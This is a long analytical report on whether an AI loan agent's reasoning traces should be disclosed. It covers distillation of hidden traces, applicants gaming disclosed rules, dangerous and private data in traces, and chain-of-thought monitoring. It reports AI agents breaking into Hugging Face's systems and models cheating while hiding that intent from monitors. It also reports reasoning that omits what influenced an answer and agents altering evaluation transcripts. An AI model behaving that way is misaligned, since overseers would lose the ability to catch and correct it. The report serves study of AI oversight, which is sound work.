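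In June, Anthropic told senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026). By September, Anthropic was reporting five distillation campaigns with nearly 200 million exchanges, 151 million of them by Alibaba (Begeek, *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude*, 2026).

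The US government has backed the companies. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes an April memo in which the White House promised to share information with AI developers, and a House bill that would create a public list of the firms responsible and allow sanctions against them. In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese firms of extracting billions of tokens and called distillation the core of their development strategy.

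There is good reason to believe that the copying happened, but how much it achieved is less certain. Toner told the senators in April that distillation can't steal a whole model and was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up. The agencies made a stronger claim in September, but they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI and Anthropic released those models in August and September 2025, months after R1 came out. Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, dismissed Anthropic's June accusations as an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

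The totals also include campaigns that weren't mainly aimed at reasoning traces. Anthropic says MiniMax targeted Claude's ability to code and use software tools, which a rival can learn partly from Claude's visible output. But Alibaba's largest campaign did target Claude's reasoning, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

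### Whether hiding traces prevents copying

All of these campaigns happened while at least some of the developers were hiding their traces, so hiding them doesn't stop rivals from trying. Zhang and colleagues tested whether it stops them from succeeding. They used readable traces from a weak open model to train a model that takes a question, an answer and optionally a summary, and writes a long trace to fit. They then gave it answers from a stronger model and trained a student model on the traces it invented.

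The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's scores on the exam problems when R1 was the model being copied and the backward-working model had learned from a much weaker one.

| What the student trained on | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 28.3% |
| R1's answers | 21.6% |
| R1's answers and summaries | 24.0% |
| Traces invented from the answers | 29.7% |
| Traces invented from the answers and summaries | 36.3% |
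| R1's real traces | 43.7% |

Zhang and colleagues rightly conclude that hiding traces does not prevent copying, but in this test it made copying considerably less effective. The real traces raised the student's score by 15.4 points, while the invented ones raised it by 8.0 points with summaries and 1.4 without. The test conditions were also fairly favorable to the copier, because DeepSeek had itself distilled the weak model from R1.

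The results were similar for GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model that actually hides its traces. The student scored 31.6% with help from the weak model and 43.7% with help from R1. Training on R1's own traces also gave 43.7%, so copying OpenAI's model added nothing on this exam, though it added about four points on a set of mathematics problems. The 10,000 queries cost $173.

Hidden traces can also leak. Developers' interfaces may return encrypted traces along with answers, and *Stealing Reasoning Traces* reports decoding some of them. The researchers kept 33 decoded traces whose length closely matched the length the developer had billed for.

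Hiding traces therefore seems to slow competitors down without stopping them, which may be enough for a developer a few months ahead of its rivals. Slowing competitors is a reasonable commercial motive for withholding traces from people who send millions of prompts, but it doesn't by itself justify giving a refused applicant no explanation.

### One applicant against ten thousand questions

A competitor trying to copy a model from its reasoning traces chooses its own questions, asks them in bulk and wants difficult reasoning on varied subjects. A loan applicant would receive one trace about one small loan, which would be little help to such a competitor.

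Suppose the lender refuses 20,000 applications a year and 2% of those applicants ask for their trace. Someone who obtained all 400 traces each year would need 25 years to collect as many as Zhang and colleagues used, and 375 years to match DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude. The invented trace is also only about 60 tokens long, so it would take roughly a million like it to provide as much text as 10,000 of R1's traces.

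A competitor copying a model can use fewer traces if it selects them carefully. *RECAST* (2026), a paper on reconstructing hidden reasoning, cites two projects that used curated traces, s1 and LIMO. The s1 project needed only 1,000, which the lender's applications would generate in two and a half years. But its researchers picked questions for difficulty and variety, whereas the loan traces would mostly apply the same short policy to different people. Anyone can already download ordinary reasoning traces. One public collection has 114,000 written by R1, and a later one has 1.2 million.

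A rival could submit fake loan applications, but each would need a believable identity and credit record, and lying on an application could be fraud. By contrast, a rival can query GPT-5.4 mini for less than two cents a question.

These estimates assume that disclosure happens on request. If every lender, employer and insurer automatically sent out full traces, there could be many millions of them, and someone might buy them in bulk. Alibaba and others reportedly bought users' conversations from resellers, and Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes that trade as harder to stop than direct attacks. Loan traces would still be poor training material, but a developer could fairly object to a rule that required releasing all of its model's reasoning.

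The developer has a better objection to letting the lender see the traces in the first place. Anybody can open a business account and claim to be a lender, so a developer that returns full traces to every business customer also returns them to copiers. If the developer withholds the traces, however, the lender can't pass them on.

### The lender's own secret

The lender may also want to protect its lending criteria. Google Threat Intelligence Group gives the example of a competitor copying a custom model built to analyse financial data. Explanations can make a simple model much easier to copy.

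A traditional credit score might multiply each of 20 factors by a weight, then add the results and a constant. A rival who sees only total scores needs the scores of at least 21 suitably different applications to work out the 20 weights and the constant. If the lender tells applicants how many points each factor contributed, a single explanation may be enough. When two late payments lower an applicant's score by 30 points, each one lowers it by 15. The rival can work out every other weight the same way, as long as the applicant's value for that factor isn't zero, and then get the constant from the total. Percentages like those in the invented post-hoc explanation reveal less, because they give the relative size of the weights but not the score needed for approval.

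Counterfactual explanations also save a rival some effort in working out a lender's rules. Suppose a lender requires applicants to have been in their current job for some minimum time between 0 and 24 months. A rival who sees only approvals and rejections can find the minimum in about five applications by halving the range each time, but needs only one if the lender explains a rejection by saying "we would have approved the loan if you had been in your current job for twelve months".

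This is a more serious objection than the one about copying the language model, because a few applicants could expose a simple scoring formula. But the lender can avoid most of the risk by leaving out the point values. The applicant needs to know that twelve months in the job would have been enough, not how many points each month is worth. For decades, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusals, and companies still sell credit scores based on secret formulas.

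A language-model agent is harder to reconstruct. It has no fixed weight for late payments, so an explanation of one refusal may not apply to a very different applicant. Its traces could still reveal the lender's written policy, including unpublished thresholds. A rival that learned the twelve-month rule would gain little without knowing how well it predicts default among the rival's own customers.

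### Confidentiality, summaries and limits

Developers could address these worries by disclosing traces only in confidence. Toner suggests letting auditors examine sensitive information on a company's premises under a non-disclosure agreement. This could work for an auditor, but confidentiality is a bad condition to impose on the applicant, who may need to show the trace to the employer, an adviser or another refused borrower. A non-disclosure agreement would also do little to stop determined copiers, since the accounts Anthropic complained about were already breaking its terms of service.

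Summaries give competitors less than full traces do, but still more than one might expect. In the experiment with R1, adding summaries to the answers raised the copier's result from 29.7% to 36.3%. The invented summary also leaves out the postcode, so the developer would help its rivals without telling the applicant the fact they most needed.

Developers can also rewrite traces so that people can still use them but models learn less from them. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, removed the model's self-talk and reordered its intermediate conclusions. A 32-billion-parameter student model scored 46.88 on a mathematics competition after training on the rewritten traces, compared with 54.17 after training on the originals. That protection is modest, and in the loan case the rewriting could remove the agent's self-talk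 "Forged? or they moved", the line that would prompt the applicant to explain the new address.

Some defences against copying could affect the decisions themselves. American security agencies advise developers to subtly alter their models' responses to suspected copiers. To detect copying, Anthropic looks for large volumes of repetitive prompts on a narrow subject, often with requests for complete reasoning. A lender that puts thousands of loan files through the same prompt might look similar, although it would not normally use hundreds of fake accounts. If a developer mistook the lender for a copier, applicants could be refused because of answers the developer had deliberately made worse.

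Limits on the number of traces seem more promising, because someone copying the model needs thousands of them, while an applicant needs only one. The developer could store each trace and release it only when the lender supplied the reference number of a disputed decision. A lender that asked for 400 a year would attract no attention, while one that asked for 10,000 in a week would have to explain why. The developer would have to keep applicants' personal data for as long as they could complain, which has its own risks. It could also release only the passages about the applicant, which would reveal even less. A rival could learn almost nothing about reasoning from the sentence "Postcode is a high-default area", but the applicant could use it to ask for a test.

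## Gaming, dangerous content and private data in disclosed reasoning

A competitor would learn very little from the invented trace, but sending it to the applicant could do harm in other ways. Applicants might use what they learn to look like better borrowers than they are. A trace can also contain dangerous information that the model left out of its answer, or private facts about other people.

### When gaming pays

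Gaming means changing what a decision rule measures without changing what the decision-maker wants to know. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that selects pupils partly by the number of books in their parents' home. Book ownership correlates with success at school, but parents who know the rule can fill an attic with books nobody reads.

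In their model, the decision-maker publishes a rule, and people then change their features if approval is worth more to them than the change costs. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, add that people who know only part of the rule have to discount the gain by the chance that the change will work. An applicant who thinks this way will:

Change the feature if G × (p₁ − p₀) > C

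G is what approval is worth to the applicant, p₀ is their chance of approval now, p₁ is their chance after the change, and C is the cost of the change, including any risk of punishment.

Suppose the invented lender also looks at the applicant's bank balance on the day it checks the file. Its loan would save the applicant 500 euros in interest compared with the next best offer, so G is 500. The table shows four changes the applicant could make if they knew exactly how the lender decides.

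| Change | Cost (euros) | Rise in chance of approval | Expected gain (euros) | Worth doing? | Makes repayment more likely? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Borrow 2,000 euros from a friend for the day of the check | 40 | 30 points | 150 | Yes | No |
| Cut spending so that every bill is paid on time | 90 | 40 points | 200 | Yes | Yes |
| Forge an employer's letter, with a 20% risk of a 5,000-euro penalty | 1,000 | 50 points | 250 | No | No |
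| Move to a low-default postcode | 3,000 | 30 points | 150 | No | No |

If the lender kept its rule secret, the applicant might guess that a higher balance or a better payment record would each raise their chances by 5 percentage points. The expected gain from either change would then be only 25 euros, so they would make neither. Secrecy would keep the applicant from borrowing money to raise their balance, but it would also remove a reason to pay bills on time.

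Vague disclosure can be worse than either. Borrowing from the friend is worthwhile if it raises the chance of approval by more than 8 percentage points (40 ÷ 500), while paying on time is worthwhile if it raises the chance by more than 18 points (90 ÷ 500). An applicant who is told only that "financial stability" matters, and guesses that each change would add 10 points, will borrow from the friend and keep paying late.

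### Telling gaming from improvement

Paying bills on time counts as improvement because the habits that prevent late payments also help an applicant repay a new loan. Borrowing money from a friend to raise a bank balance is gaming, because the money is gone the next day. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) defines this difference in terms of cause and effect, and proves that anyone who successfully encourages improvement must have solved a causal problem.

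The twelve-month rule shows why this can be difficult. If a steady income helps people repay, an applicant who stays in their job for five more months becomes a better borrower. But if cautious people just tend to stay in jobs longer, staying to satisfy the rule does little to make an applicant more likely to repay. The lender could find out by checking whether applicants who waited and reapplied repay as reliably as those who already had twelve months when they first applied.

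Some changes only correct the decision-maker's information, which is neither gaming nor improvement. For example, an applicant who sends proof that their employer has moved is no more creditworthy than before, but the lender now has the right facts.

A lender can gain from openness when the changes people make to get approved also improve their real outcomes, as *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (2020) points out. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) compares a rule trained to encourage improvement with a standard one on five datasets. In all five, a larger share of the people who responded to the new rule really improved.

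How easily applicants can game a decision depends less on the form of the disclosure than on what the lender measures. A counterfactual explanation gives applicants an exact target. This is harmless if the target is twelve months in a job and the lender checks the employment contract, but if the target is one day's bank balance, applicants can borrow money to meet it. The lender could prevent this by using the average balance over six months. If borrowing 2,000 euros for that long cost the applicant 240 euros, it would exceed the expected gain of 150 euros, even with the rule fully public.

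Gaming is a particularly poor reason to hide the postcode. Cofone and Strandburg cite postcodes as an example of information people are unlikely to game, because moving house costs so much. An applicant could give a friend's address, but the credit report would probably expose that.

### How much disclosure costs the decision-maker

Some of the best evidence comes from a field experiment in Kenya, reported in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020). In the experiment, 1,557 people used an app that recorded how they used their phones, much as some Kenyan lenders do. In some weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were, for example, high earners. Some also saw the payment formula. In one example from the study's 2026 appendix, participants would get 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts they sent and another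 1 for every 10 evening texts, plus 5 for every 10 calls they made.

*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), a later version of the study, reports that showing people the formula made standard rules perform 23% worse, but made rules designed to anticipate gaming perform only 9.3% worse. The latter took account of how easily people could change each behaviour. For instance, it is easier to send more texts than to get other people to call.

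Conventional lending should be less vulnerable to gaming, since changing an employment history takes more effort than making extra calls. But a loan of 8,000 euros is a much stronger incentive than 1,000 shillings.

The comparison also assumes that a secret rule stays secret. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) argues that applicants who can't see a rule try to work it out and game their best guess. Even a question on a form can give them a clue. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in which a census added a question about flat-screen televisions, and people trying to look poorer then underreported owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey. Secrecy may therefore mostly disadvantage applicants who have nobody to ask about the rule.

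Decision-makers also have their own reasons to exaggerate the risks of disclosure. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) warns that worries about gaming and trade secrets can hide self-interested motives for secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg note that a decision-maker can respond to gaming by choosing a better measure, but secrecy may serve its interests better.

### Exceptions for fraud detection and law enforcement

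The case for secrecy is stronger when the people who study a rule want to defeat it. If the police announce where they will test for drunk driving, drunk drivers can take another road. Loan applicants can't avoid a lender's checks this way, because they need the lender to assess them. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) finds a similar contrast in theory. A decision-maker who picks rules partly at random does better by hiding the choice from a pure adversary, but by revealing it to people whose interests partly match the decision-maker's.

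The law reflects this difference. Article 23 of the GDPR allows EU and national laws to restrict people's right of access when necessary and proportionate to prevent or detect crime. The AI Act excludes systems that detect financial fraud from its high-risk category for credit scoring, and Colorado's new act excludes fraud prevention.

Such exceptions can cover too much. Cofone and Strandburg describe a lawsuit over stop-and-frisk searches in New York, in which the police resisted handing over their data because it would reveal where and how often they stopped people. Without that information, it would be very hard to show that the police were stopping people unfairly.

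Much of the harm from withholding reasons falls on people wrongly flagged as fraudsters. Suppose 10,000 people send letters from their employers to the invented lender, and 100 of the letters are forgeries. The agent flags 90 of the forgeries. It also flags 2% of the 9,900 genuine letters, or 198, mostly because the employer has moved or changed its name. So 198 of the 288 people flagged, or 69%, are honest. If the lender tells them only that "the risk was too high", none of them knows what to correct.

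The lender also has reason to worry. If it told every flagged applicant about the address check, forgers would start copying the right address from the company register. If 45 of the 90 forgeries then got through, at 8,000 euros each, the lender could lose up to 360,000 euros. But an employee could phone each employer on a number from the register. At five minutes a call, 10,000 calls would take about 830 hours and cost about 25,000 euros at 30 euros an hour. Forgers would gain much less from knowing about this check, so the lender could tell applicants about it.

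Even when a check depends on secrecy, the lender can name the fact in doubt and ask for proof without describing how it detects forgeries. How much more it should say depends on what a dishonest reader could do with the information. Arunkumar accepts that full reasons can help someone probe a security system, but thinks that, on balance, an agency should give full reasons when it refuses benefits.

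### Dangerous content

A reasoning model may work through a dangerous request in some detail before refusing it. The answer is then harmless, but the trace contains part of what the model refused to provide. *TRACE* (2026), a set of tests for software that screens AI output, was designed around this problem. Of the 18 screening models it covers, 14 did best at judging users' requests, and traces were the hardest text to judge. *ReasoningShield* (2025) offers a likely explanation. Traces are much longer than answers and full of false starts and contradictions, so unsafe passages are harder to find.

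This gives the developer of a public chatbot a good reason not to show every trace. The reason seldom applies to a decision on an 8,000-euro loan, because nothing in a bank statement or an employer's letter would normally lead a model to write about weapons or cyberattacks. The same is true of most decisions about jobs and benefits. An application to work in a chemical laboratory or a disability claim that describes an overdose could be an exception, but even then the decision should depend on the person's qualifications or needs, not on hazardous technical detail.

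An applicant could also deliberately put unrelated material into their file. The lender can cut any passage unrelated to the loan from the reasoning it discloses, since the applicant doesn't need it to challenge the refusal. If the lender's agent wrote about explosives while assessing a loan, the lender would also want to find out why.

### Private data

Private data is a more ordinary problem, because a loan file contains a lot of it. The employer's letter may give the name and direct phone number of the manager who signed it, and bank statements may show payments to a former partner. Models tend to copy such details into their reasoning traces.

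In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models the details of fictional users and told them to write placeholders such as "<name>" instead of those details. Depending on the model, between 19% and 78% of the reasoning traces contained private data anyway. Most models used a placeholder in about 1% of traces or fewer. In a sample of leaks, about three quarters occurred because the model recalled the detail it was considering. For instance, a model deciding whether to reveal someone's age tends to write the age down first.

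*Safer Reasoning Traces* (Ahrend, Eder and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with 11 kinds of personal data, from names to credit card numbers. On average, the models revealed the data in 52% of tests when asked directly and in 86% when also asked to reason step by step. The researchers were trying to extract the data, so these rates don't describe everyday use.

Both studies counted details about the user. Exposing these details matters less if the lender sends the trace only to the applicant, who already knows their own age and income. The problem is harder when the trace contains other people's data. Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, gave models fictional records of three people in settings such as a hospital portal and a tax office, and told them to show the logged-in user only their own record. Someone else's data appeared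 in the reasoning but not in the answer in 3% to 49% of replies, depending on the model. These requests were also designed to obtain the data, but adding an instruction not to repeat personal data in the reasoning made no significant difference.

*Stealing AI Reasoning Traces* (Schneier, 2026) reports on an August study of recovered traces that contained 367 pieces of personally identifying information and 182 login credentials.

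A trace may also contain new information about the applicant. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) found that a model can combine harmless-looking facts into a sensitive conclusion that appears in the trace but not in the answer. The loan agent might notice regular payments to a pharmacy and a drop in salary, and write that the applicant is probably ill. The applicant has a strong claim to see this conclusion, especially if it is wrong. But they may have to show the trace to their employer to get the address confirmed, and they might not want the employer to see the conclusion.

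The applicant's interests sometimes conflict with someone else's. If the manager had told the lender in confidence that the applicant was about to lose their job, the trace would reveal both the warning and who gave it. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the EU's top court left it to a data protection authority or a judge to resolve such conflicts.

### Redaction and its alternatives

Redaction means removing sensitive passages before release. Ahrend and colleagues compared several automatic tools for spotting personal data in model output. The best, a large language model, caught about 85% of it on average, while simple pattern matching caught 41%. A smaller specialised tool missed more than the language model overall but was better at catching the riskiest items, such as card numbers. Every tool struggled with DeepSeek-R1's long traces. Otroshi Shahreza found that models often reason in English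 and translate records as they go, so a filter that looks for the exact German or French wording would miss the translated records.

Redaction can also affect the decision if it happens before the model answers. When Green and colleagues replaced private data in the trace at that stage, the model's usefulness fell by about 8 percentage points on average. The lender can avoid this by redacting a copy of the trace after the agent has decided.

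An employee could check the result. If 400 refused applicants a year asked for their traces and each check took ten minutes, the work would take about 67 hours a year. The employee would have to avoid removing too much. If the employer's name and address were blacked out, for example, the applicant could not tell what the agent had doubted. A sensible rule would be to leave in anything that came from documents the applicant supplied.

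Summaries of a model's reasoning do not reliably protect confidential information. In *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never revealed a secret password in its answers but often did in the summaries of its reasoning.

Delaying disclosure suits a police investigation that will end, or a fraud check that the lender is about to replace. It does little to protect the manager, whose phone number will still be private next year, and it could seriously harm an honest applicant who needs the money now.

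The lender could also withhold the trace and write out its reasons.

| Remedy | Gaming | Dangerous content | Other people's data | What the applicant may lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Redacted trace | Little help, unless the lender also removes thresholds | Helps if someone spots the passage | Helps, but automatic tools miss some | Facts removed by mistake, such as the employer's address |
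| Summary | Helps if it omits exact thresholds | Usually helps | Unreliable | Factors it leaves out, such as the postcode |
| Delay | Helps if the rule changes before release | No help | Little help | The chance to respond in time |
| Reasons instead of the trace | Depends on what the lender measures | Avoids the problem | Avoids most of it | Evidence that the lender left something out |

A letter that mentions the late payments, the time in the job and the employer's address would contain nothing dangerous and no private facts beyond those the applicant supplied. It would also be hard to game if the lender verified all three. But the lender could leave the postcode out of the letter, and the applicant would have no trace to compare it with.

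## How disclosure affects the monitoring of AI systems

AI developers use reasoning traces to catch models that misbehave. Some safety researchers fear that this would stop working if the public could read the traces, because developers would train their models to write traces that look good. The applicant in the invented case might then receive the whole trace and find no mention of the postcode, even if the agent had used it.

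### What monitors look for

A monitor is usually a second language model that reads the first model's trace, its actions or both, and flags anything suspicious. Software can then block the action or alert a person. Reading the trace is useful because models that misbehave often write down what they are doing. Korbak and colleagues give examples of traces containing "Let's hack", "Let's sabotage" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to".

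In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the incident. OpenAI believes that its current trace monitoring, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

A reasoning trace can be complete enough for monitoring but too incomplete to explain a decision to the person affected. Suppose a lender's AI agent invents a figure in 50 of 1,000 applications instead of looking it up in the credit report, and its trace shows this in 40 of them. A monitor that catches those 40 has found the problem, and the lender can fix it for everyone. But the other 10 applicants would not learn about it from their own traces. A monitor's flag also only has to make somebody check the file, whereas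 an applicant may take the trace as a full account of the decision.

Applicants can benefit from monitoring without seeing any reasoning traces. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) lists financial services among the high-stakes settings where AI agents may work. The hypothetical lender could use a monitor to hold any refusal whose trace mentions a postcode until an employee has looked at the file.

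The agent's developer may also be monitoring it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company now monitors all customer use of the model with tools, and its monitor reads the reasoning traces. If the lender's agent ran on Astra, OpenAI's software would read reasoning that the lender couldn't see in full. The monitor looks for agents that act against their instructions or do damage, so it might not flag reasoning that relies on a postcode.

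### Measuring monitorability

*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a particular property of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. This depends on the monitor as well as the model. A reasoning trace in French might contain everything relevant and still be useless to a monitor that can't read French. A trace does not have to be faithful, as long as it reveals the property.

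The OpenAI researchers multiply two rates to get a score:

Monitorability score = share of bad cases the monitor flags × share of other cases it leaves alone

If the lender's monitor flags 40 of the 50 applications with an invented figure, and 19 of the other 950, its score is (40 ÷ 50) × (931 ÷ 950), or 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.784. A monitor that flags cases by tossing a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. One that never flags anything scores 0, although it classifies 95% of the applications correctly. Its accuracy would rise if the agent invented fewer figures, so accuracy is a bad way to compare models that misbehave at different rates.

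To calculate the score, researchers have to know which cases are bad. Guan and colleagues use three kinds of test for this.

| Kind of test | How researchers know the right answer | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intervention | They change the input and measure whether the model's answers shift | Adding a hint to a multiple-choice question |
| Process | Only a few methods can solve the problem | A mathematics problem that requires one of a few theorems |
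| Outcome property | The result gives the conduct away | An impossible programming task, which a model can only pass by cheating |

Most of the models tested were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Monitors that saw only the reasoning trace did much better than those that saw only the model's actions and final answers, and monitors that saw everything generally did best. Longer traces were usually more revealing. Training by trial and error, the method that produces reasoning models, did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale used at the time.

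Monitorability was generally quite low when traces were short, and the invented trace in the loan case is only about 60 tokens long. The lender could set its agent to reason for longer, or use a smaller model that reasons for longer and does about as well. Guan and colleagues call the resulting loss of ability or extra computation a "monitorability tax". An applicant who asked for the trace would also have more to read.

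Asking the model follow-up questions also helped monitors. Guan and colleagues gave the monitor the new reasoning trace that the model wrote while answering. Hao and colleagues found that models usually hid the inserted reason when asked about it later, but they looked at what the model told the person asking rather than at its reasoning trace.

### How much control models have over their traces

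Monitoring would be unreliable if models could freely control what they write in their reasoning traces. According to gentic.news' *OpenAI's New Safety Metric* (2026), OpenAI reported in March 2026 that models such as GPT-5.4 Thinking mostly could not, and regarded this as encouraging. The test pairs an ordinary question with an instruction about the trace, such as to use only lowercase letters, and counts how often the model follows the instruction.

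That finding was out of date within six months. In OpenAI's comparison of traces between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of traces, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. OpenAI treats greater control as a warning sign because it makes traces less trustworthy, although obeying an instruction about lowercase letters is not the same as concealing misconduct.

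OpenAI reported at the same time that Astra's monitorability had decreased. The decrease came mostly from shorter reasoning traces that left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needs. In most tests, the gap with GPT-5.6 Sol narrowed or closed when the traces were longer. Astra can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning, which leaves a monitor with only Astra's actions to examine.

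In one test, researchers added a patient's opinion to a set of health questions, which shifted Astra's answers. Astra's traces tended to give a rationale that sounded independent instead of mentioning the opinion, and they were less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's even when they were longer. Yet Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. In Young's hint tests, by contrast, traces had revealed far more than answers. It therefore seems unwise to write a law on the assumption that the trace always reveals more than the answer.

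Control also matters because a lender can give its agent instructions. If a lender using a model like Astra expected applicants to read the agent's traces, it might be able to change what the traces include through the prompt, without the developer retraining the model.

### Why publishing traces might spoil them

The argument that disclosure harms monitoring has four steps:

1. Traces are informative because developers mostly reward models for their answers, not for how their reasoning reads.
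2. Publishing traces exposes developers to complaints, bad publicity and lawsuits.
3. Developers respond by training models to write traces that look acceptable.
4. The models go on behaving as before, but their traces no longer reveal it.

Korbak and colleagues warn that making traces visible to users "could backfire" in this way. They also note that users could spot and report problems, and they make no recommendation either way.

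The best evidence concerns what happens when a developer trains a model's reasoning traces to look acceptable. In a 2025 experiment on programming tasks, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its trace showed an intention to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated, but its traces often no longer showed the intention. Guan and colleagues also applied direct training pressure to models' traces, and their tests detected that the models had become harder to monitor.

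There is much less evidence that publication leads developers to train traces this way. Korbak and colleagues cite no complaint or lawsuit that had this effect. Two companies' decisions do fit the argument. OpenAI hid o1's traces because it did not want users to see traces that it hadn't trained to follow its policies. DeepSeek showed everyone R1's traces, which it had trained partly with a safety scorer.

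DeepSeek's training may have had the predicted effect. In Anthropic's hint test, R1 mentioned hints more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet overall, but less than half as often as Claude did when the hint involved unauthorised access. A scorer that discouraged embarrassing admissions could produce that pattern. However, the two models differ in many other ways, and DeepSeek may have wanted presentable traces regardless of who would read them.

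Publication could also affect traces without anyone intending it. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their responses. Korbak and colleagues point out that if raters can see the trace, they may prefer responses whose reasoning sounds pleasant, and the model will learn to write that way. This seems fairly easy to avoid, because developers can hide traces from raters and still release them to others.

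Hiding traces doesn't guarantee that they stay informative. OpenAI has hidden its models' full traces since 2024, and it is fairly confident that it did not significantly grade Astra's traces directly, yet they became less informative. Publication can't have caused this, because the full traces were hidden, though publishing them might have made it worse.

### Who would feel the pressure in the loan case

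If the applicant sued over the postcode, they would normally sue the lender, which does not train the model. The lender could complain to the developer, switch to a model whose traces reveal less, or train an open model itself. A developer with hundreds of millions of chatbot users probably wouldn't change its training because of 400 traces a year from one lender. But if every lender and employer had to hand over traces, business customers might well start asking for models whose traces reveal less.

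Each trace about a refused loan or job also carries more legal risk than a typical chatbot trace. A sentence such as "Postcode is a high-default area" could be evidence in a discrimination case, while a strange remark in a conversation about recipes might briefly embarrass the developer. The pressure created by disclosure would therefore depend more on the consequences a single sentence could have for the company than on the number of traces disclosed.

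### Summaries and rules against training on traces

A developer could try to protect its reasoning traces by publishing only summaries of them. It would train the summarising model to write politely and leave the original reasoning alone. This works well for tone. A summary could replace "forged?" with "we could not match the address on your employer's letter", which is more polite and more useful to the applicant.

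Disclosing a summary instead of the full reasoning trace works less well for facts that could lead to a lawsuit. If the summary mentions the applicant's postcode, the applicant can complain about it as they could about the trace, and the developer or lender has the same reason to want it removed. A summary that omits the postcode protects the trace only by keeping the applicant uninformed, and a court could still order the lender to produce the original trace.

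A more direct remedy is a rule against training reasoning traces to look good. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, recommends roughly this in its *Issue Brief* (2026). It asks developers to avoid training traces for any purpose other than improving outputs and actions, "all else equal". It also declines to recommend public disclosure, so that developers can keep traces authentic without outside pressure to "sanitize" them.

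If developers reliably followed the rule, they could publish traces without making them less useful for monitoring, so the forum's caution makes sense only if it expects developers to break the rule under pressure. That may be realistic. But the forum's members also have a commercial reason to hide traces, since competitors can train on them, so the safety argument for hiding them deserves some scrutiny.

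An absolute rule could also prevent some improvements in safety. Korbak and colleagues think that training a model's reasoning directly might in some cases make the model much safer, and the forum also allows for this if research shows that the benefit justifies some loss of monitorability. A narrower rule could still forbid developers from training a model to omit specific things from its reasoning, such as its use of a postcode. Someone outside the company would need access to its training records to check that it complied.

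### Evidence from open models

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its reasoning traces, so these models offer a rough test of whether making traces visible to users makes them useless for monitoring. So far it has not. In Young's study of open models, most traces acknowledged the hint that had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose traces users could also read, acknowledged hints much less often in Anthropic's test, but the methods were too different to compare the two results.

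Guan and colleagues found that OpenAI's models tended to be more monitorable than the other developers' models they tested. This may not be a result of hiding traces, because the developers also differ in their training methods and OpenAI designed the tests.

Open-weight developers may also face less pressure than a company such as OpenAI would, because a lender that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines is the obvious party to sue over a refused loan. A better test would follow one developer that changed its practice, such as Anthropic, which showed full traces and later switched to summaries. If displaying the traces had made them harder to monitor, models trained after the switch should be easier to monitor than the general trend would predict. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, since developers change much else from one model to the next.

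### Relying on the developer's word

When a developer hides its models' reasoning traces, outsiders mostly depend on the developer to report what is in them. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing unfavorable findings about Astra, which nobody could have learned from the short summaries its customers receive. But a less candid developer could keep such findings to itself.

There are partial checks. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), by AISI researchers, reports on tests of leading models before their release and concludes that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. After the Hugging Face incident, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. Henry stresses how much this left out. The investigators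 could not question the main model involved, and METR's report does not mention any examination of the model's internal activity.

METR also found that agents had altered about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all in small ways, and could not rule out that it had missed others. A lender that keeps traces as evidence should therefore store them somewhere the agent can't edit.

Disclosure to applicants would add a different kind of check, because applicants know things about their own circumstances that a monitor does not, such as that their employer has moved offices. However, if publication led developers to tidy their systems' reasoning traces, the public would see more text but have less reason to trust it, and experts would lose one of their main monitoring tools.

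### Access for courts and regulators only

If only courts and regulators could read traces, some of the pressure would disappear. Nobody would post screenshots of odd reasoning, and users' reactions to traces would not influence training. Very few traces would leave the company. If ten of the lender's 20,000 refusals a year went to court, judges would see one trace in 2,000.

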